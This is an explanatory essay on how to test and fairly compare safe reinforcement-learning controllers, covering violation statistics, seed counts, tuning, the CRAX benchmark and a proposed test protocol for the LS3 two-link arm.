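If a controller has a 1 per cent chance of entering a forbidden region at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of entering one at least once in a 100-step episode is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Keeping the risk per episode to 1 per cent would require a risk per step of about 0.01 per cent.

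Real steps are not independent, because an arm in the zone now will probably still be there at the next step. If the tip spends 1 per cent of all steps in the zone, in episodes of 100 steps, it might be there for one step of every episode or for all 100 steps of one episode in every hundred. The same cost rate could therefore mean a violation rate per episode of anything from 1 to 100 per cent. In Safety Gym's 1,000-step episodes, a policy with an average cost exactly at the usual limit of 25 may violate in as few as 2.5 per cent of episodes or in all of them.

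Wagner and colleagues object to positive limits when a violation is catastrophic, because no number of such failures is acceptable. They also argue that a positive limit mixes up the definition of the problem with a setting of the training method. They accept positive limits for wear or resource use, where occasional violations do little harm. Their objection is convincing for a pane of glass, but a team that demands zero violations has to decide how much testing is enough.

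### What a clean record can show

No finite test can prove that a controller never violates. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean record does not rule out at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

| Clean episodes | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
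| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hundred clean episodes thus still allow a violation rate of about 3 per cent.

The formula also assumes that episodes are independent, which may not be true for the LS3 arm because it always starts from the same point. If the simulator adds no noise and the policy always chooses the same action for the same images, all 100 test episodes will be identical. LS3's own planner samples plans randomly, so its episodes differ, but a policy network tested without random actions could have this problem. Varying the starting pose slightly would fix it.

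Testing one controller thoroughly is also weak evidence about the method that trained it, because some training runs turn out much worse than others. Researchers therefore repeat training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. By the same formula, if every run produces an acceptable controller, the method's true share of bad runs could still be as high as 63 per cent after three runs, 45 per cent after five and 26 per cent after ten.

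Ray and colleagues used three runs per task in 2019. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used five in its Safety-Gymnasium experiments. The benchmark *CRAX* uses ten, after a test in which confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that. Five to ten runs are therefore reasonable for estimating an average, but too few to reliably find a failure that affects one run in twenty.

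### What a fair comparison holds equal

Methods being compared should learn from the same recordings of violations. LS3 and the safety critic in Recovery RL learned from deliberate violations, while Wilcox and colleagues started SACfD from successful demonstrations only. They had tried training part of SACfD on all the recordings, but this hurt its performance. LS3's advantage over SACfD may therefore come partly from its training data.

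The total should also include recorded violations. At the published rates, LS3 commits about 25 violations over 250 training episodes on the arm, and SACfD commits about 36. LS3 also needs 50 recordings of violations, which bring its total to at least 75, while SACfD's stays at about 36. The recorded violations may deserve less weight if people supervised them, and a team can reuse the recordings for other tasks with the same forbidden zone.

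Tuning matters as much as data. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, each method needs a comparable opportunity to perform well, though not identical settings, and researchers should publish the range of settings they searched. For safe learning, they should also not choose settings by reward alone. Wilcox and colleagues report how many settings they tried for SACfD and Recovery RL, but not for LS3. LS3's planning horizon, safe-set threshold and safe-set discount also differ between tasks.

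Reporting the best setting's score from the same runs used to choose it also exaggerates performance. If five settings are equally good, the highest-scoring one will appear better than it is by about 1.2 standard errors on average. Retraining with the chosen setting on new seeds and reporting that score removes this bias.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* takes the settings for its comparison methods from their original publications, because those used the same tasks. This saves a lot of computing, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier researchers tuned their methods as carefully and the code behaves the same way.

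Different implementations of the same algorithm may well behave differently. The three implementations of CPO that Ji and colleagues compared differed in both reward and cost. On a simulated humanoid with a speed limit, all three met the cost limit, but their rewards were 71, 36 and 5 per cent of PPO's. A new method could beat the weakest implementation and still score far below the strongest.

The rule for what happens after a violation should be the same for every method. LS3 freezes the arm, Recovery RL ends the episode and Safety Gym lets it continue, so their violation counts are not comparable. Ending episodes early also changes how many episodes the arm gets in training. In 25,000 steps, an arm that always runs for 100 steps gets 250 episodes, while one that enters the forbidden zone at step 20 every time gets 1,250 episodes and 1,250 violations.

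Controllers should also be compared using the same observations. Wilcox and colleagues gave every method the same stacked images for the arm and the same processed images of the cable for the surgical robot. Scores from images and scores from lidar should not be ranked together, because a lidar reading already identifies the hazard.

The comparison methods should suit the claim. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a new method should be expected to beat plain PPO on violations, since PPO ignores them. It recommends also comparing the new method with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, a filter based on barrier functions, a hand-written safety rule and a cautious method that learns from stored data.

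### A large retest in 2026

*CRAX* meets several of these conditions. It tests seven safe-learning methods, plus plain PPO, on eight tasks, one of which uses a reacher. It runs on graphics processors and trains up to 200 times faster than comparable benchmarks on ordinary processors, which makes it practical to tune every method's settings and repeat each run ten times. It then tests the final policy from each run for 128 episodes.

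No method was best on all the tasks, so one safe-learning method can be called better than another only on a specific task. The tests also showed that learning safe policies from camera images remains largely unsolved, which matters for the LS3 arm.

The scores distinguish fairly well between competent controllers and those that stay safe by doing nothing. One column gives the share of tasks on which a method stayed under the cost limit of 25, and another counts "wins", the tasks on which it earned the highest reward among methods under the limit. A motionless robot could be safe on every task but would win only where every working method broke the limit. However, the cut-off is abrupt, so a difference within the noise, such as 24.9 versus 25.1, can determine whether a method is eligible to win a task.

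Training in simulation runs for 500 million steps, 20,000 times as many as the 25,000 steps in 250 episodes on the LS3 arm. A method that does well after that much simulated training may still be useless on a real arm, where it can train for only a few hours.

### A protocol for the two-link arm

The following protocol applies these points to the LS3 reacher. The numbers are suggestions.

1. Publish the position and size of the zone, the length of a step and the number of stacked images. Start each episode from a pose drawn at random from a small, published range.
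2. Give every method the same images and the same 200 recordings. Report the recorded violations next to those in training.
3. Freeze the arm at its first entry during training and count one violation. When testing finished controllers, let the arm continue and also count the steps it spends in the zone.
4. Include a motionless arm and the controller that made the successful recordings, as well as a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian method and Recovery RL. Let Recovery RL try thresholds low enough to give the arm time to brake.
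5. Try 20 settings per method. Among those that keep the violation rate under 5 per cent, choose the one with the most successes without violation. If none does, choose the one with the lowest violation rate. Then discard these runs.
6. Train each method ten more times with new seeds, for 250 episodes each, and report cumulative successes and violations.
7. Test each finished controller for 300 episodes without further learning. Report how many had a success only, a violation only, both or neither.
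8. Calculate confidence intervals from the ten run averages. The 3,000 test episodes are not independent, because each controller supplies 300 of them.

The 5 per cent limit should be fixed before training. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its violation rate is below this limit, a single controller can have at most eight violations in its 300 test episodes, a measured rate of 2.7 per cent. Methods whose controllers pass would then be ranked by success without violation, which would put the motionless arm last even though it passes easily.
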